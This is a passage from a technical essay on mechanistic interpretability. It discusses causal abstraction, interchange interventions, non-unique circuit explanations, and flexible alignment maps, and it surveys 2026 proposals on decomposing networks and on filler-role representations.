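for every intervention $i$ under study. Here $\omega(i)$ is the matching intervention on the simple model, and $\tau$ translates the network's activations into values of the model's variables. As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, this equation does not by itself say where in the network each variable sits. Constructive abstraction adds that information. It partitions the neurons into one group per variable, plus a group of leftovers, and translates each group separately.

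Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with a network that adds three numbers. They hypothesize that the network first computes $x + y$ and then adds $z$. To test this, they use an interchange intervention: they run the network on two inputs and patch the activations that should hold $x + y$, if they are right, from the second run into the first. The output should then be the second input's $x + y$ plus the first input's $z$.

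Some networks pass this test for more than one hypothesis. Suppose the hidden neurons copy the inputs, so that $h_1 = x$, $h_2 = y$ and $h_3 = z$, and the output neuron adds them. The first input is (1, 2, 3) and the second is (10, 20, 40).

| Hypothesis | Neurons copied from the second run | Predicted output | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $x + y$, then add $z$ | $h_1, h_2$ | $(10 + 20) + 3 = 33$ | 33 |
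| First $y + z$, then add $x$ | $h_2, h_3$ | $1 + (20 + 40) = 61$ | 61 |

Both hypotheses pass for every choice of inputs, because the output depends on each pair of neurons only through the pair's sum. Yet they divide the hidden neurons differently, and the network adds neither pair before it computes the output. A realist can reply that a better description is that the network holds three separate numbers and adds them in one step. On this view, the other two descriptions do not compete with it, because they follow from it by grouping neurons. A pluralist can accept all of this and still prefer a coarser description for some purposes.

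The test does reject some hypotheses. Suppose another network has only two hidden neurons, $h_1 = x + y$ and $h_2 = z$. The hypothesis that it adds $y$ and $z$ first now fails. After the swap, this hypothesis predicts 61 for the input (1, 2, 3) and 62 for (2, 1, 3), but both inputs produce the same hidden activations, so no way of reading the hidden layer could produce both answers.

Trained networks may fit none of the candidates exactly. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) studies partly faithful abstractions by training GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10. It tests each layer against five hypotheses: that the model has added nothing yet, one of the three possible pairs, or all three numbers.

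### Which translations should count?

A variable often does not correspond to any group of neurons. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) therefore defines a distributed version of the test, in which the researcher rewrites the activations in new coordinates, swaps values there and converts the result back. Geiger's group tried this on a network that received two pairs of objects and had to output whether the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. They hypothesized that the network separately computes whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. This hypothesis did not fit any groups of neurons, but it did fit one layer's activations after they were rotated.

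It is difficult to decide how much rewriting to allow, as Geiger and colleagues illustrate with two small circuits for the same task. The first circuit computes whether the first pair of objects matches ($B_1$) and whether the second pair matches ($B_2$), then outputs yes if $B_1$ and $B_2$ agree. The second circuit computes $D_1$, which is the same as $B_1$, and $D_2$, which is the final answer, computed directly from all four objects without separately computing whether the second pair matches. But $B_2$ is true exactly when $D_1$ and $D_2$ agree, so an invertible translation turns the second circuit into the first.

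This translation requires strange interventions. To set $B_1$ to "match" in the second circuit, a researcher must set $D_1$ and replace the rule for $D_2$ with one that depends only on the second pair. Geiger and colleagues conclude that whether a system implements an algorithm depends on which translations we allow, and that the answer should depend on what we want from the explanation. This adds a pluralist element to a theory that otherwise treats implementation as a matter of causal fact.

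### Units chosen for a purpose

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* makes the dependence on purpose explicit. It treats units as causal mediators, which are intermediate variables through which an input affects an output. The usual measure of a mediator's importance is its indirect effect. If $m$ is some measure of the output and the mediator $z$ normally takes the value $z_1$ on input $x$, the effect of changing it to $z_2$ is

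$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid \mathrm{do}(z = z_2)).$$

In the first addition network, changing $h_3$ from 3 to 40 on the input (1, 2, 3) changes the output from 6 to 43, an effect of $6 - 43 = -37$. The same formula works for a neuron, a head, a direction or a whole layer, so it gives no reason to prefer any of them.

The survey compares mediators by how fine-grained they are, whether they are a bottleneck for the computation, and whether they belong to the model or need an extra trained module to find them. A researcher can test single neurons one by one, but the number of possible groups of neurons doubles with each neuron added. Directions that combine neurons may be easier to interpret, but finding them requires training an extra module.

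If a model refuses a request, it may have detected toxic content, or it may have reacted to the mention of a demographic group. Telling these explanations apart requires units that carry one kind of information without the other, and a whole layer would carry both. But a whole layer could be a good choice for finding the depth at which the refusal is determined, because it is a complete cut, meaning that no information can bypass it.

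The survey also calls for standard evaluations that compare different kinds of mediator on the same task. These comparisons matter because the purpose does not always determine which division to use. Two divisions may serve the same purpose but give conflicting accounts of how the network works.

### How many explanations fit one network?

Méloux and colleagues tested this possibility by fixing the purpose and counting the explanations. They trained a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. The network was small enough for them to run every circuit in it by itself, and 85 computed XOR perfectly.

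They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates. One neuron can often be read as more than one gate. For example, a neuron that adds its two inputs outputs 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four possible combinations. It computes OR if we count anything above 0 as "on", and AND if we count only 2 as "on". A reading had to be consistent from one layer to the next, but the 85 circuits still had an average of 535.8 valid readings each, or 45,543 in total.

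Méloux and colleagues also started with candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched them. Two algorithms passed the interchange test perfectly, at a total of 159 different sets of locations, so neither the algorithm nor its location was unique.

In further experiments, as the hidden layers increased in size from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had only one reading of its circuits. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

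These totals overstate the disagreement. Adding a harmless connection to a working circuit produces another working circuit. Two algorithms can also both be coarse summaries of a more detailed account, as in the addition example. And XOR has only four distinct inputs, apart from added noise, so the tests have few chances to reject an explanation. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. Still, a perfect score on the standard tests does not establish that an explanation is unique, even for a tiny network that researchers can search exhaustively.

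### When the translation does the work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a more general result about translations, which they call alignment maps. If a researcher may use any invertible map on each layer, every algorithm for a task passes the interchange test on every network that performs the task. The proof makes a few further assumptions:

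- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough room to place the algorithm's variables in the right order.

The theorem depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. If the activations identify the input, a sufficiently complicated map can compute any of the algorithm's intermediate values from them. It can then convert the result into activations that produce the required output. The theorem doesn't apply to the addition network with two hidden neurons, because that network gives (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) the same activations. This exception probably doesn't cover language models, since Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random weights almost always gives different inputs different activations.

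Their experiments suggest this is also a practical problem. They tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on a task like the one with Alice and Bob, where the model must name the person who receives something. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a flexible nonlinear map, models of every size got a perfect score on the interchange test even when their weights were random. The two smallest models never learned the task, even when fully trained. The map must therefore have supplied much of the computation that the test attributed to the network.

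Flexible maps can also make apparent differences between layers disappear. In a small network trained to compare pairs, linear maps recovered the variables well in the first layers but much less well in the third. With nonlinear maps, the score was almost perfect at every layer, so the test no longer showed where the variables were.

### Replies

The simplest reply is to allow only linear maps. Geiger and colleagues explain that this is plausible because later parts of the network can probably easily read any information that a linear map can read. They knew of no pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks can. One such network stored a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and the symbol's position in the vector's length.

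Sutter and colleagues' results partly support the restriction. As the largest Pythia model trained, scores with linear maps rose roughly in step with its ability to do the task, while scores with the most flexible map were almost perfect from the start. The researchers admit that this makes the linear view attractive, but they have no formal argument for it. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so they may also have learned part of the task.

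*Parasite Features* (2026) finds a related fault in some linear maps, which link causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Making the maps stricter has a drawback, because maps restricted to rotations failed to find meaningful representations in tasks that needed more flexibility.

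Another reply is to test the map on new material. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, its score was low. Their theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that a learned map will work on new data. Testing on new material seems a better safeguard than a fixed limit on the type of map, because it directly checks whether the map generalizes.

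Méloux and colleagues also suggest stricter causal tests, which could require researchers to account for all of a network's states and justify leaving any part out. They doubt that choosing the smallest circuit would be enough, since an account with one extra neuron could still be the right one. They also take seriously the reply that uniqueness doesn't matter. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different basic quantities but make the same predictions. An engineer who only needs to predict or control a network might likewise be content with either of two explanations. But anyone who wants to know whether the network performs a certain step cannot accept two accounts that disagree about it.

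### Two proposals from 2026

In *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) ask when a classifier can be divided at all. They divide it into parts that each recognise certain classes, and they focus on inputs near the decision boundary, where a tiny change can alter the predicted class. Test accuracy is a poor measure of performance on these inputs. Their definition mainly requires that the parts together give the same answers as the original on nearly all inputs near the boundary, and that each part be smaller than the whole network and overlap little with the others. Without the second requirement, several copies of the whole network would count as a valid division.

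Lee and colleagues found that language transformers mostly met the definition in their tests, while image models often failed near the boundary. They take this as a sign that many visual tasks are hard to decompose, but their search may have missed good decompositions. The definition also allows more than one set of parts, and the researcher has to decide how close to the boundary to look and how much disagreement and overlap to accept.

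McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, propose a different kind of unit. A sum of word features cannot distinguish "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats". They suggest that networks pair each element, or filler, with a role such as subject or object. The pairing multiplies the filler's vector by the role's vector to make a matrix, and the matrices for all pairs add up. If "cats" is (1, 2), "dogs" is (3, 1), the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1), the two nouns in "cats chase dogs" give

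$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&3\\2&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Exchanging the nouns swaps the matrix's columns, whereas adding the word vectors without roles gives (4, 3) in either order. A final linear map turns the matrix into a vector like those in the network. As with colours and shapes, storing fillers and roles separately takes far fewer vectors than storing every combination.

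To test the idea, McCoy and colleagues trained a model with exactly this structure to imitate a network's internal representations, then replaced the originals with the imitations. The network's behaviour changed little, if at all. They found such structure in seven large language models, and tested one of them, GPT-OSS-20b, in arithmetic, logic, computer code and language. They also edited a representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that the network behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. The imitations worked even for sentences with "scientist" as the subject when the model producing them had been trained without any such sentences.

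This is unusually good evidence for a unit because it combines precise edits with success on new combinations. But the researchers have to propose the roles, and a good fit for one set of roles does not rule out other sets. The equation also replaces the process that produces a representation, so it describes the representation without explaining how the network's layers compute it.

### Tests that could rank two divisions

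Predicting behavior on new inputs is the test closest to Mayer's reason for studying internals. It can distinguish between divisions that look equally good on familiar data. For example, the cross-layer transcoder matched a small network on all 16 training inputs but missed one of the network's steps. The new inputs have to differ from the old ones in a way that matters to the hypothesis, such as new names or new combinations of words and roles.

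Precise edits test whether a division lets someone change one thing and leave the rest alone. In the first addition network, the three-part description predicts the effect of changing $h_2$ alone. The description with a single variable for $x + y$ predicts the effect of a new value for the pair, but it has no separate variable for $y$. The finer division is therefore better for precise edits, although it has more parts to keep track of.

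A method can be stable across repeated runs on one network or across separately trained networks. If researchers apply a method twice to the same network and get different parts, as happened with parameter decomposition, at least one of the results is incomplete or arbitrary. If they train two networks from different starting weights and the method finds different parts in each, the method may be working correctly, because one network might hold $x + y$ and $z$ while the other holds $x$, $y$ and $z$ separately. A realist about the parts of one network therefore does not have to expect the same parts in every network.

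The last test is description length, which Sharkey and colleagues suggest might be a better target than sparsity. One would add up the lengths of the proposed algorithm, the map that connects it to the network, and a list of the cases the algorithm gets wrong. Counting the map would penalise an account of a random network in which the map performs all the computation.

Description length would also help us decide between a simple account with exceptions and a complicated one without them. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that correctly judges whether two objects are the same, except for one pair of different objects that it treats as the same. An algorithm with a special rule for that pair would match the network exactly, but the simpler algorithm may explain more, because it lets us say that the network has made a mistake. We would compare the length of the description needed to list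 the exception with the length needed to state the special rule.

The result still depends on the language used for the descriptions, so hold_my_fish's point about frameworks applies here too. Switching from one general programming language to another changes the length of the shortest description by at most a fixed amount. That hardly matters when one division has a far shorter description than another, but it can reverse their order when the lengths are nearly equal.
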